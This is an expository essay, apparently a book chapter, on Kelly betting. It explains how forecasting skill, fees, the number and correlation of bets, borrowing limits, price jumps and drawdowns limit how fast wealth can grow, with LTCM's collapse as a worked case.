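Someone who knows the future for certain can stake everything on every event. But if an event that is going to happen is priced at q, betting on it multiplies the predictor's wealth by only 1/q, which adds ln(1/q) to the logarithm of that wealth. The gain is very small when everyone already expects the event, because q is then close to 1.

| Price of the likelier outcome | Gain if it happens | Gain if it doesn't | Average events to double wealth |
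|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 90 cents | 11% | 900% | 2.1 |
| 99 cents | 1% | 9,900% | 12.4 |

The last column assumes that the market's probabilities are right on average, so that a 99-cent contract pays out 99 times in 100. The predictor's average growth then equals the entropy of the market's forecast. At a price of 99 cents, more than 80% of that growth comes from the one contract in 100 that doesn't pay out. More accurate markets leave fewer surprises to predict, so even a perfect predictor's money grows more slowly.

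Real forecasters also face outcomes that are partly random, and Stiffelman's decomposition helps show how much this reduces growth. For a market in which one outcome pays, he writes the growth rate as a money term minus an entropy term minus a divergence term. The money term is the average logarithm of the payouts, and the entropy term is the uncertainty of the outcome. The divergence term, the only one that depends on what the bettor does, measures how far the bettor's division of the money is from the true probabilities.

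For the 60% coin, the money term is ln 2, or 0.693, because a winning dollar returns two. The entropy term is 0.673. A bettor who divides the money perfectly has no divergence, so the money grows at the remaining 0.020 per toss. The coin's randomness makes this growth rate 97% lower than a perfect predictor's. A more intelligent bettor who sees only past tosses can't recover any of the difference, because the tosses are independent.

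The same reasoning limits any forecaster, however intelligent. Computation can bring a forecast closer to the best one that the evidence supports, but it can't increase the information the evidence contains about the outcome. Better sensors, more data or access to private records could raise the ceiling by adding evidence. Nobody knows how much of the apparent randomness in elections, wars or share prices would disappear with better evidence, so the height of the ceiling in those cases is an open empirical question. The bound applies only to bettors who forecast events without influencing them, which excludes someone who can profit by fixing a match.

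### Fees

The analysis so far has assumed that the bookmaker takes no cut. Kelly called this cut the "track take" and showed that it changes the strategy. With a track take, spreading money over all the outcomes loses some of it, so the bettor has to hold some cash instead.

The rule against betting without a positive edge also has an exception. If one outcome is favourable, it can be right to bet on another that loses money on average. Suppose a football match has a 50% chance of a home win, a 30% chance of a draw and a 20% chance of an away win, and the three bets cost 40, 32 and 33 cents per dollar of payout. Only the home win has a positive edge. By Kelly's formula, the bettor should stake about 21% of wealth on the home win and 7% on the draw, even though the draw bet loses an average of about six cents per dollar staked. The draw bet works as insurance for the home bet and raises the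 growth rate from 0.0204 to 0.0249.

On prediction markets the fee usually depends on the price. *Public Opinion as an Option* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee as 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars, with the total rounded up. That is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract before rounding. Under the rules in force until 20 November 2026, Polymarket used the same formula, with rates of 0.07 for cryptocurrency markets, 0.05 for sports, 0.04 for politics and zero for geopolitics. It charged only takers, who accept an existing offer, and not makers, who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it. A forecaster could therefore avoid the fee by posting an offer, but might not find a taker while the bet was still a good one.

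*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) defines a contract's effective price for a taker as its posted price plus the fee. A Kelly bettor can use this effective price in place of q in D(p||q). With the 1.75-cent fee, a 50-cent contract has an effective price of 51.75 cents.

| True probability, posted price 50 cents | Bets to double without a fee | Bets to double with a 1.75-cent fee |
|---|---|---|
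| 51% | 3,470 | no bet worth making |
| 52% | 866 | about 55,000 |
| 55% | 138 | 327 |
| 60% | 34 | 50 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.05 |

The fee hardly affects a perfect predictor, but it reduces growth by more than 98% for a bettor with a two-point gap. Growth depends on the square of the gap, so when the fee shrinks the gap from 2 points to 0.25, growth falls by a factor of 64.

Bookmakers usually take more. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on football betting, puts the margin in its English Premier League odds at around 5.3%. If that margin is split evenly between two equally likely outcomes, a bet that pays $1 on either one costs nearly 53 cents. At that price, a forecaster who is right 55% of the time would need more than 600 bets to double their money.

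In *Short-horizon mean reversion in cryptocurrency markets*, Kitron and Wengrowicz (2026) found that prices tend to reverse direction from one 15-minute period to the next. Their model predicted Bitcoin's direction correctly 52.3% of the time on data it had not seen. An even-money bet with that accuracy every 15 minutes would double a bettor's wealth in about a week. But a correct prediction on Bitcoin earns only the size of the price move, which is usually tiny. When the model traded only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose above 56%, but the average profit before costs peaked at about 0.013% per trade, while buying and selling cost at least 0.05%. None of the 183 currency pairs they studied earned enough to cover that cost at any level of confidence, and trading every five minutes gave worse results. Kitron and Wengrowicz, who run an automated cryptocurrency trading system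 based on a variant of the model, say that traders with lower costs might capture some of the edge.

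## From growth per bet to growth per year

A 51% forecast is worth almost nothing with one bet a year but a great deal with 10,000. Investments have no set number of bets, because their prices move continuously. Growth per year lets us compare all of these, and under ideal conditions it depends only on the interest rate and the yearly Sharpe ratio S.

### Half the square of the Sharpe ratio

Thorp derives the result by splitting a coin toss into smaller and smaller tosses. He starts with an investment that returns either m + s or m − s over a year, with equal probability, so its mean return is m and its standard deviation is s. An investor puts f times their wealth into it and earns interest at rate r on the rest, or borrows at the same rate if f is above 1. Thorp then replaces the yearly toss with n independent smaller ones, each with mean m/n and standard deviation s/√n, which keeps the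 mean and variance for the whole year the same.

Since ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, each small toss adds about (r + f(m − r))/n to log wealth through the average return and takes away about f²s²/(2n) through volatility. The remaining terms shrink faster than 1/n, so they vanish as n grows, and the year's growth rate becomes

g(f) = r + f(m − r) − s²f²/2.

For single bets this parabola was an approximation, but here it is exact. It peaks at f* = (m − r)/s². Putting that stake back into the formula gives

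g = r + (m − r)²/(2s²) = r + S²/2.

At full Kelly, the expected profit above interest is S² a year, and volatility drag removes half of it. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) notes that the economist Robert Merton studied the continuous-time problem in 1969 and Thorp studied it in 1975.

| Yearly Sharpe ratio S | Growth rate above interest | Typical wealth after a year, starting with $100 | Doubling time, ignoring interest |
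|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | $102 | 35 years |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | $113 | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | $165 | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 2 | $739 | 4 months |
| 3 | 4.5 | $9,000 | 8 weeks |

Doubling the Sharpe ratio S quadruples the growth rate. It also doubles the size of the swings, because the yearly standard deviation of log wealth at full Kelly equals S. At S = 2, about one bettor in six loses money over the year.

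The stock market is near the top of the table. Thorp's estimates for the S&P 500 give S = 0.33, which adds 0.056 to an interest rate of 0.06, for a growth rate of about 0.116. An investor who put all their money in the index and borrowed nothing would get 0.099. If borrowing cost 8% instead of 6%, the best leveraged portfolio would grow at 0.100, hardly better than not borrowing. For comparison, shares in Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway grew at about 0.24 a year from 1964 to 1998, which doubled an investor's money about every three years.

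### Skill and breadth

A forecaster can reach a high Sharpe ratio by being very accurate or by making a great many bets. Richard Grinold put the two together in 1989 in what he called the fundamental law of active management, and CFA Institute (2026) still teaches it to investment professionals. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states the law as

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth.

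The information ratio is a manager's average return above a benchmark, divided by the risk taken to earn it. If the benchmark is cash, the information ratio equals the Sharpe ratio. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which measures skill per bet. Breadth is the number of independent bets in a year.

The square root comes from the standard deviation. N independent bets of the same size have N times the expected profit and N times the variance of one bet, so their standard deviation is only √N times as large. The ratio of expected profit to standard deviation is therefore √N times the ratio for a single bet.

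On even-money bets, a forecaster who is right with probability p has a skill per bet of 2p − 1. At 51%, that is 0.02. With 10,000 independent bets a year, S is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, and the growth rate is S²/2 = 2 a year.

The information formula gives the same answer. A gap of one percentage point at even odds is worth 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 per bet, which adds up to 2 over 10,000 bets. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) shows why the two formulas agree. When forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution and skill is small, the mutual information in one forecast is about half the square of the skill. Over N bets, this adds up to N × skill²/2, which is S²/2.

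Noguer i Alonso calculates that a strategy with one independent bet per trading day needs only about 0.026 bits of information a day for a Sharpe ratio of 3, and about 0.10 bits for a ratio of 6. On even-money bets, 0.026 bits a day means being right about 59% of the time. He suggests using this calculation to check claims about trading strategies. If a strategy's results on past data imply more information about future prices than an analyst estimates the data contains, the strategy has probably just fitted noise.

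More bets can make up for less accuracy. To reach S = 2, a forecaster who makes one even-money bet a week has to be right 64% of the time. With one bet each trading day, 56% is enough, and with a million bets a year, 50.1% is. But each bet still has to earn more on average than it costs to place, and Kalshi's fee on a 50-cent contract is enough to cancel the expected profit of a forecaster who is right 51% of the time.

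Skill also tends to fall as breadth rises. *Quant 4.0* (2023), a survey of AI in quantitative investing, points out that a trader can get more bets by acting on weaker signals, but more of those signals will be false. Polakow and Gebbie (2018), in *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?*, argue that each new field needs its own expertise. An analyst who understands South African industrial companies may know little about Chinese private equity. This may limit a general AI forecaster less than a human analyst, but the AI will presumably still take its best bets first. Suppose the forecaster with 10,000 bets at 51% adds another 10,000 at 50.5%. Each new bet adds a quarter as much growth as an old one. Growth rates from independent bets add up, so doubling the number of bets raises yearly growth by only 25%, from 2 to 2.5.

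### Bets that move together

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the bets are independent. Suppose the forecaster makes all 10,000 bets at the same time, and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of 0.01. It would take about 40,000 joint observations of a single pair to distinguish that correlation from zero.

But 10,000 bets form about 50 million pairs. If each bet has a variance of 1, the bets themselves contribute 10,000 to the variance of the total. Each pair adds 2 × 0.01, and together the pairs add about a million. The variance is therefore about 101 times as large as it would be with independent bets, while the expected profit is unchanged. Menchero gives a general formula for breadth, and when all bets have the same edge and every pair has the same correlation ρ, it reduces to

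effective number of bets = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the result is about 99. The Sharpe ratio is then 0.02 × √99, or about 0.2, and the growth rate falls from 2 to 0.02. At that rate, money takes 35 years to double instead of four months.

Adding more bets hardly helps, because the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 100 here. S therefore can't rise above 0.2. Menchero reports a similar limit from earlier work by Ding and Martin, who let a manager's skill vary from period to period. In their model, the information ratio approaches average skill divided by the standard deviation of skill as the number of assets grows. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends estimating a manager's information ratio this way.

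A correlation of 0.01 would result if the forecaster were right 51% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of five percentage points from one batch of bets to the next. This could happen if all the forecasts relied on the same view of the economy, which was right in some years and wrong in others. If each batch contained 10,000 independent bets, accuracy would vary by only about half a point between batches, so comparing whole batches is a much better test of independence than comparing pairs of bets.

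Correlations in real markets are often far higher than 0.01. Polakow and Gebbie analysed just over four years of daily returns for 41 of the most heavily traded shares in Johannesburg. Using a common statistical rule of thumb, they found that the shares moved in no more than eight independent ways. Gold-mining shares moved together, and so did bank shares. Adding the main South African government bonds raised the number to nine, and adding 13 international stock and bond investments raised it to 13. A forecaster who was equally skilled on all 41 shares and counted them as 41 independent bets would overestimate the growth rate about fivefold.

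In Menchero's calculations, the effective number of bets varies widely with the strategy. In a model with 2,500 stocks and a single common source of risk, a common volatility only 5% as large as each stock's own cuts the effective number of bets to under 400. He also applied his formula to eleven standard investment signals, using an April 2015 risk model of the American market. Across the 3,000 stocks of the Russell 3000 index, a bet on company size is equivalent to about 90 independent bets, and a bet on company growth to about 1,700. Within the S&P 500, the growth bet is equivalent to even more than 500 independent bets, because some of the risks offset one another.

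Forecasts can also overlap in time. Someone who predicts each day how a share will do over the next 21 trading days makes 252 forecasts a year, but consecutive forecasts cover almost the same period. The year contains only about twelve separate 21-day periods. *The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026), which derives Grinold's law from a limit on information, likewise divides the number of observations by the length of the overlap, and reduces the count further when market conditions persist.

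### Limits on borrowing

The formula g = r + S²/2 assumes that the investor can take a position of any size. The best position, as a multiple of wealth, is S divided by the investment's volatility, so skilled forecasters with low-risk strategies have to borrow the most. The Kelly position in the S&P 500 was 2.2 times wealth on Thorp's estimates. For a strategy with S = 2 and a volatility of 10%, it is 20 times wealth, so the investor has to borrow $19 for every dollar of their own.

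Few lenders would allow that. The strategy earns 20% a year above interest on each dollar invested, so if the position is twice the investor's wealth, the annual growth rate above interest is 2 × 0.20 − 2² × 0.10²/2 = 0.38.

| Largest position allowed | Growth above interest at S = 2 | Doubling time | Growth above interest at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times wealth | 0.195 | 3.6 years | 0.395 |
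| 2 times wealth | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 0.78 |
| 5 times wealth | 0.875 | 9.5 months | 1.875 |
| 10 times wealth | 1.5 | 5.5 months | 3.5 |
| No limit | 2 | 4 months | 8 |

The last column keeps the volatility at 10% and doubles the Sharpe ratio. Without a borrowing limit, growth quadruples, as the formula S²/2 implies. With a tight limit, it only about doubles, because the forecaster earns twice as much on each dollar but can't invest more dollars.

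With a limit of twice wealth, the forecaster runs a yearly volatility of 20% instead of the 200% that would maximise growth. The lost growth is half the square of the difference, or (2 − 0.2)²/2 = 1.62. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* shows that this loss equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those for which the smaller position would be best. A forecaster with S = 2 and this limit takes the same position as an unrestricted one with S = 0.2.

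Thorp describes a real case with almost the same numbers. In 1997 Art Quaife worked out the Kelly portfolio for a company that could invest in Berkshire Hathaway, a biotechnology firm called BioTime, an S&P 500 fund and Treasury bills. Using 63 months of past returns, he calculated that with unrestricted borrowing the company would take a position of about 20 times its wealth and grow at a rate of 2.10 a year. The best growth rate was 0.62 with the usual limit of twice wealth, and 0.36 with no borrowing.

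Scaling the unrestricted portfolio down to twice wealth would have given a growth rate of only about 0.43, but Quaife reached 0.62 by changing the mix. Most of the unrestricted portfolio was in the S&P 500 fund, which had a low risk and a moderate return. Under the limit, he dropped the fund and held only the two stocks, which had higher average returns and more risk, because the limit made return per dollar matter more than return per unit of risk. Thorp called the unrestricted portfolio foolish, partly because the data came from a great bull market. When Quaife used more cautious estimates, the growth rate at twice wealth fell from 0.62 to 0.19.

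A borrowing limit reduces growth more when gains are taxed. Thorp considers a tax that takes a fixed share of every gain and refunds the same share of every loss. It reduces return and volatility in the same proportion, so S doesn't change, and an investor who can borrow freely offsets the tax by taking a larger position. At a rate of 45%, the 20-fold position becomes 36-fold and growth above interest is still 2. An investor whose position is limited to twice their wealth can't enlarge it, so their growth above interest falls from 0.38 to 0.21.

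Other restrictions reduce the Sharpe ratio. Many funds aren't allowed to sell short, for example, so they can't act fully on a forecast that a share will fall. Menchero measures this effect with the transfer coefficient, the correlation between the returns of the manager's portfolio and those of the best unrestricted one. The Sharpe ratio is proportional to this coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.5 halves S and cuts the maximum growth rate above interest by three quarters.

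### When prices jump

The continuous formula also assumes that the investor can adjust the position after every price change. An investor who has borrowed can then sell a little after each small fall, so wealth never reaches zero. Brockwell (2023), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, points out that this protection depends on continuous trading, which he considers unrealistic.

Real prices sometimes fall too fast for an investor to sell in time. An investor holding shares worth 20 times their wealth is wiped out by a sudden fall of 5%. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 23% in one day, enough to bankrupt anyone holding more than about 4.4 times their wealth in it. Thorp's estimates for Berkshire Hathaway gave a Kelly position of 6.2 times wealth and a growth rate of 0.50, but he advised against it because such a fall was possible. He treated twice wealth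 as a conservative choice, with a growth rate of 0.295. Even at that level, a 23% fall would cost the investor 46% of their wealth and leave them holding 2.85 times what remained. To get back to twice their wealth, they would have to sell about 30% of their shares during a crash.

Garivaltis (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios for Jump Diffusions*, works out Kelly's rule for prices that can jump. The position, as a multiple of wealth, has to stay below 1 divided by the largest possible sudden loss, as a fraction of the price. In his example, a stock has ordinary volatility of 15% and jumps about once a year, doubling or halving with equal probability. The continuous formula, applied to the ordinary movements alone, gives a position of 2.27 times wealth, which would bankrupt the investor the first time the price halves. The correct position is 0.585 times wealth, with a growth rate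 of 0.113.

Rarer and smaller jumps matter too. The strategy with an average return of 20% above interest and ordinary volatility of 10% might also suffer a sudden loss of 10% about once in ten years. If its average return including these losses is still 20%, its Sharpe ratio falls only from 2 to 1.9. The continuous formula would give a position of 18 times wealth and growth of 1.8, but any position above ten times wealth would bankrupt the investor at the first sudden loss. The best position is about 9.2 times wealth, with growth of about 1.26, and even then each sudden loss takes 92% of the investor's money. At twice wealth, the jumps barely affect growth, which stays at about 0.38.

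Prediction-market contracts are an extreme case, because a contract can fall to zero in a single step when the result comes in. As with the ten coins tossed together, simultaneous stakes can't add up to more than the bettor's wealth, but the 51% forecaster's 10,000 stakes of 2% would total 200 times wealth. So even if the bets are fully independent, the forecaster can reach a growth rate of 2 only by reusing the same money many times during the year.

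| How long each batch of bets takes to settle | Bets open at once | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under two days | 50 | 2.0 | 4 months |
| A week | 192 | 0.90 | 9 months |
| A month | 833 | 0.23 | 3 years |
| A year | 10,000 | 0.02 | 35 years |

Each row has 10,000 independent bets a year at 51%, with no fees. When the bets take a year to settle, the forecaster can stake each dollar only once and earns 2% on it. More bets of the same quality would reduce the risk but couldn't raise that return. A forecaster who is good at predicting elections a year away therefore needs a much larger edge per bet to grow money as fast as one who can bet on events that settle within a day or two.

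## Drawdowns and the price of larger stakes

Kelly's stake maximises growth but brings very large losses along the way. A drawdown is a fall in wealth, measured from either the starting level or the highest level so far. If a bettor's wealth starts at $100, rises to $400 and drops to $150, the drawdown is zero from the start and 62.5% from the peak.

### The chance of ever losing half

We can find the risk of a large fall with the 60% coin from 1/W, where W is the wealth of a player who starts with one dollar and stakes 20% of their wealth on each toss. After the first toss, 1/W is 1/1.2 with probability 0.6 and 1/0.8 with probability 0.4, so its average is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Later tosses don't change 1/W on average either, so its average stays at 1.

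Suppose the player stops if wealth ever falls to half its starting value or less. If that happens, 1/W is at least 2 when the player stops. Otherwise, wealth eventually grows without limit and 1/W goes to zero. The average of these outcomes has to be 1, so the chance of ever losing half is at most 50%. The chance is exactly 50% if wealth moves in steps too small to jump past the halfway mark.

The same argument works for other stakes, with a different power of W. In the continuous model, with interest at zero, a bettor who stakes k times the Kelly fraction has log wealth that grows by S²(k − k²/2) a year, with a variance of k²S². The average of W^(−a) then stays constant when a is twice the growth divided by the variance, which is 2/k − 1. When wealth first reaches a fraction x of its starting level, W^(−a) equals x^(−a), so the chance of this multiplied by x^(−a) must equal 1. That gives

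P(wealth ever falls to a fraction x of the start) = x^(2/k − 1).

Thorp admits that he left a factor of 2 out of the exponent in early versions of his chapter. Don Schlesinger then posted more general formulas online in 1997. The continuous model approximates small discrete bets well. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, Thorp calculates an exponent of 1.0002 at full Kelly, compared with 1 in the model.

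The chance of halving before doubling follows in the same way. W^(−a) is 2^a if wealth halves first and 2^(−a) if it doubles first. Its average must be 1, so the chance of halving first is 1/(1 + 2^a).

| Multiple of Kelly (k) | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of halving before doubling | Chance of ever losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
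| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 31% | 24% | 2% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 44% | 46% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

A bettor who stakes k times the Kelly amount gets k(2 − k) of the maximum growth rate. Betting half Kelly instead of full Kelly reduces growth by a quarter and lowers the chance of ever losing half the bankroll from 1/2 to 1/8. Betting 1.5 times Kelly gives the same growth as half Kelly but makes that loss more than six times as likely. Thorp notes that at twice Kelly, bettors in practice quit during a deep fall or can no longer afford the minimum bet.

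Thorp reports that most blackjack players and teams he knew of strongly preferred half Kelly or something close to it. Half Kelly also leaves a margin for overestimating the edge, which is a separate reason to stake less. However, wealth grows more slowly. With S = 2, typical wealth takes 4.6 years to multiply by 1,000 at half Kelly, compared with 3.5 years at full Kelly.

Someone who mainly wants to be sure of making a profit gets there sooner with smaller stakes. If full Kelly grows at 10% a year, it takes 80 years before the bettor has a 98% chance of being ahead. At half Kelly it takes about 36 years. (Thorp gives 26.7 years, which overlooks half Kelly's slower growth.)

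### A better forecaster has the same falls, sooner

The exponent doesn't depend on the size of the edge, so two full Kelly bettors, one with S = 0.5 and the other with S = 2, each have a 50% chance of ever losing half their starting bankroll. The better forecaster stakes more, and growth and variance both rise with S², so one year of their betting has as much growth and variance as 16 years of the other's.

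A forecaster who improves can use some of the gain to reduce risk. A forecaster with S = 1 who bets full Kelly has a yearly volatility of 100% and a growth rate of 0.5. If S rises to 2 and the volatility stays at 100%, the forecaster is betting half Kelly. Growth triples to 1.5, and the chance of ever losing half drops to 1/8.

At full Kelly, interest changes the exponent to 1 + 2r/S², which matters mostly when S is low. On Thorp's estimates for the S&P 500, which include a 6% interest rate, the chance of ever losing half falls from 50% to about 24%. For a forecaster with S = 2 and the same rate, it falls only to 49%.

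Limits on borrowing change the risk of a large loss far more. The forecaster with S = 2 and 10% volatility, who could hold positions of only twice their wealth, was betting a tenth of the Kelly stake. In the continuous model, their chance of ever losing half their starting wealth is about two in a million. The remaining danger comes from things the model leaves out, such as sudden price jumps.

Thorp's partnership seems to have operated even further below Kelly. By 1998 it and its successors had compounded at about 20% a year for 28 and a half years, with a volatility of about 6%. At a 6% interest rate this implies an S of about 2, so full Kelly would have had a volatility of about 200%. The partnership's volatility was about 3% of that. A long record without a disaster probably makes the strategy look safer than it was, so the true Kelly position was presumably much smaller than these figures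 imply.

### Falls from the peak

If a bettor stakes less than twice the Kelly fraction, the bankroll eventually rises above its starting level and never returns to it. Drawdowns still continue indefinitely, because each new high becomes the peak from which later losses are measured.

Wealth today is below half its peak if some run of bets ending today lost more than half of the bettor's wealth. Because the bets are independent and all alike, this is as likely as wealth ever falling below half its starting value over a long series of bets. The formula x^(2/k − 1) therefore also gives the long-run share of time that wealth spends below a fraction x of its peak. A full-Kelly bettor spends half the time below half their peak wealth, and a half-Kelly bettor spends an eighth.

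These falls also come early. In the continuous model at full Kelly, the first 50% fall from a peak comes after an average of 0.61/S² years. That is eight weeks for a forecaster with S = 2, whose typical wealth takes four months to double, and about two and a half years for one with S = 0.5. At half Kelly, the average wait is about seven times as long. A forecaster managing other people's money will have trouble with these falls, since clients and lenders usually look at the loss since the last peak.

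### Simulated bettors and real ones

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation that Ziemba and Donald Hausch published in 1986. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each with an edge of 14%. The odds range from even money, with a 57% chance of winning, to 5 to 1, with a 19% chance. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

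| Result after 700 bets, starting with $1,000 | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Average | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Worst run | $18 | $145 |
| Best run | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs that ended with more than $100,000 | 166 | 1 |
| Runs that ended with more than $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended with $500 or less | 84 | 10 |

The growth formula predicts medians of about $16,900 and $8,300, close to the simulated ones. The worst full-Kelly run lost 98% of the money despite 700 favourable bets at the right stakes. A full-Kelly bettor has a 50% chance of falling to half the starting money at some point, but only 84 full-Kelly runs ended at or below that level, because most runs that fell that far later recovered.

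Ziemba also gives results for 2,000 runs of the same model. The worst full-Kelly run ended with $4 and the best with $319 million. That one run accounts for 30% of the $524,195 average. With an eighth of the Kelly stake, every run ended between $587 and $6,330.

Unlike simulated bettors, real ones often abandon their rule after a loss. In Haghani and Dewey's experiment with the 60% coin, quite a few players thought they should raise their bets after losing, whereas Kelly betting lowers them. Only five of the 61 players had heard of Kelly's rule, and two of those still did badly. One barely doubled the starting $25, and the other was about even after some 100 flips. The average payout was $91, while a simple fixed-share strategy would have earned just under $240. The players made mistakes of similar size throughout the half hour, so practice didn't seem to help, though half an hour is a short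 time to learn.

Haghani and Dewey also simulated players who always stake 5% or always stake 40%. About 70% of each group reached the $250 limit, compared with 95% for stakes between 10% and 20%. The 40% players did this well despite a slightly negative growth rate because the game in effect ended at $250, so they needed only one lucky run to multiply their money by ten. The simulation therefore understates the risk of overbetting for someone who wants to keep compounding.

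### Rules that cap the loss

A bettor can also set a limit on losses first and then look for the fastest growth within it. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) does this with limits such as less than a 10% chance of ever losing 30% of the starting bankroll. The best stakes under such a limit are very hard to compute, so the paper replaces the limit with a stricter condition that a computer can handle easily.

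Let R be the factor by which one round of bets multiplies wealth. If the average of R^(−λ) is at most 1, the chance of ever falling below a fraction x of starting wealth is less than x^λ. To limit the chance of ever losing more than 30% to 10%, λ is set to ln 0.1/ln 0.7, or about 6.46. Bets that meet the condition with this λ also have at most a 1.1% chance of ever losing more than half.

With a single two-outcome bet, the method gives a fraction of the Kelly stake. In the continuous model that fraction is about 27%, which keeps 46% of the maximum growth. With several bets, the method can also change how the money is divided among them. Busseti and colleagues tested it in 10,000 simulated series of 100 rounds, with 19 simultaneous bets, some of which occasionally doubled the money staked or lost 80% of it.

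| Strategy | Growth per round | Chance of falling 30% below the start |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 0.062 | 40% |
| Risk-constrained, with a guarantee of at most 10% | 0.043 | 7% |
| Risk-constrained, adjusted to about 10% in simulation | 0.047 | 10% |
| Fractional Kelly with the same risk | about 0.035 | 10% |

Cutting the risk from 40% to 10% reduced growth by about a quarter with the new method and by more than 40% with fractional Kelly. The full-Kelly portfolio had put much of its money on one bet. Fractional Kelly shrinks every stake in proportion, while the new method also spread the money more widely. In a second test with smoother, more share-like returns, the two methods did about equally well, and both reduced growth by over 40%. The new method therefore seems most useful for bets with occasional extreme results.

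Investors who want to limit falls in wealth from its peak need a different rule, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou worked out in 1993. The investor sets a floor at a fixed fraction of the highest wealth reached so far and takes a position in proportion to the money above the floor. If wealth is at its peak of $100 and the floor is $70, the position is based on $30. If wealth then drops to $80, only $10 is above the floor, so the investor has to cut the position by two thirds.

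When interest is zero, the share of full-Kelly growth the investor keeps in the long run equals the largest fall allowed. With a 30% limit, a 1% gain on the capital above the floor adds only 0.3% to wealth at a peak, and the floor then rises with the new peak, so long-run growth is 30% of the full-Kelly rate. If S = 2, the doubling time rises from four months to about 14. Half Kelly gives up less growth, but it doesn't limit how far wealth can fall.

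The guarantee depends on being able to sell continuously as prices drop. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives an example where this is impossible, a bet that gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05. The Kelly stake is two thirds of wealth, and the expected largest fall is about 90%. To reduce that fall to 20%, the bettor has to cut the stake to about 10% of wealth, which lowers the growth rate from 0.040 to 0.009 per bet. A bettor using the mean-variance approximation would stake everything, which makes the growth rate negative.

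### Long-Term Capital Management

As a partner at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), Haghani had seen a much larger loss than any in his experiment. The bond trader John Meriwether founded LTCM in 1994, and it collapsed in 1998. Its partners also included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics.

The fund bought bonds that looked slightly too cheap, sold short similar bonds that looked slightly too expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. Each trade earned very little per dollar, so the fund borrowed heavily. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *When Genius Failed*, it had close to $30 of assets for every dollar of its own as early as 1995.

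Lleo and Ziemba (2014), in *How to Lose Money in Derivatives*, give returns after fees of 19.9% for the part of 1994 in which the fund operated, 42.8% in 1995, 40.8% in 1996 and 17.1% in 1997. Good trades were getting harder to find by 1997. The partners responded by returning $2.7 billion of the fund's $6.7 billion to investors while keeping similar positions, so that the profits would be larger relative to the remaining capital. That left $129 billion of positions on $4 billion of equity, about 32 to 1. (Other accounts put the equity nearer $5 billion.)

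The payout raised the ratio of the fund's stake to its wealth by about two thirds. An increase of that size would take a fund from 60% of Kelly to full Kelly, or from 1.2 times Kelly to twice Kelly, where growth is zero.

In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its bonds. Investors everywhere sold risky debt, and the extra yield on emerging-market bonds over American ones rose from 6 percentage points in July to 17 in September. Trades that had looked unrelated lost money together. LTCM lost about 95% of its capital. On these figures, a dollar left in the fund from the start would have grown to about $2.80 by the end of 1997 and then shrunk to about 14 cents.

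Lleo and Ziemba blame overbetting, and Thorp agreed. Compounding My Interests' *How did Ed Thorp Win in Blackjack and the Stock Market?* reports a talk in which he called the fund's strategy "the anti-Kelly" and said its team thought Kelly's approach made no sense.

Jorion (2000) argues in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short stretch of history and concentrated its bets. The University of Houston's *Case Study* similarly says that the partners trusted computer models in which the long and short positions largely cancelled out. If so, the partners could have followed Kelly's rule and still failed. The Kelly position is inversely proportional to the square of the volatility, so a fund that aims for half Kelly but believes its volatility is half the true figure actually takes twice the Kelly position.

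Others put more weight on the fund's lenders. Capital Gains' *The Real Lesson of Long-Term Capital Management* stresses that rivals had copied the trades and that much of the funding was short-term. Risk of Ruin's *Inside Long Term Capital*, a podcast that follows partner Eric Rosenfeld's account, describes the fund's last days, when the bank Bear Stearns warned it would cut off access to the fund's cash and positions. Without cash, the fund couldn't meet its lenders' demands for more collateral.

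Kelly betting assumes that a bettor can reduce the position after every loss, which was hardly possible at leverage of 32 to 1. A 1% loss on $129 billion of assets would have taken about a third of the equity and raised the ratio to 47 to 1. To get back to 32 to 1, the fund would have had to sell about $40 billion of assets while its imitators were selling the same ones.

The speed of LTCM's 95% loss is stronger evidence of overbetting than its size. Even a full-Kelly bettor has a 5% chance of ever losing that much, but in the continuous model, a full-Kelly bettor with S = 2 has about one chance in 1,800 of losing it within three months. Either the stakes were above Kelly or the risks were much larger than the partners believed, and nobody knows the fund's true expected return and volatility well enough to say how much each contributed.

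The columnist Han Dieperink compares LTCM with Situational Awareness, the investment fund of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting rapid progress in AI. By Dieperink's account, Aschenbrenner had to sell positions at steep discounts, even though his forecasts about AI may still be right.

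## Whether maximum growth is the right aim

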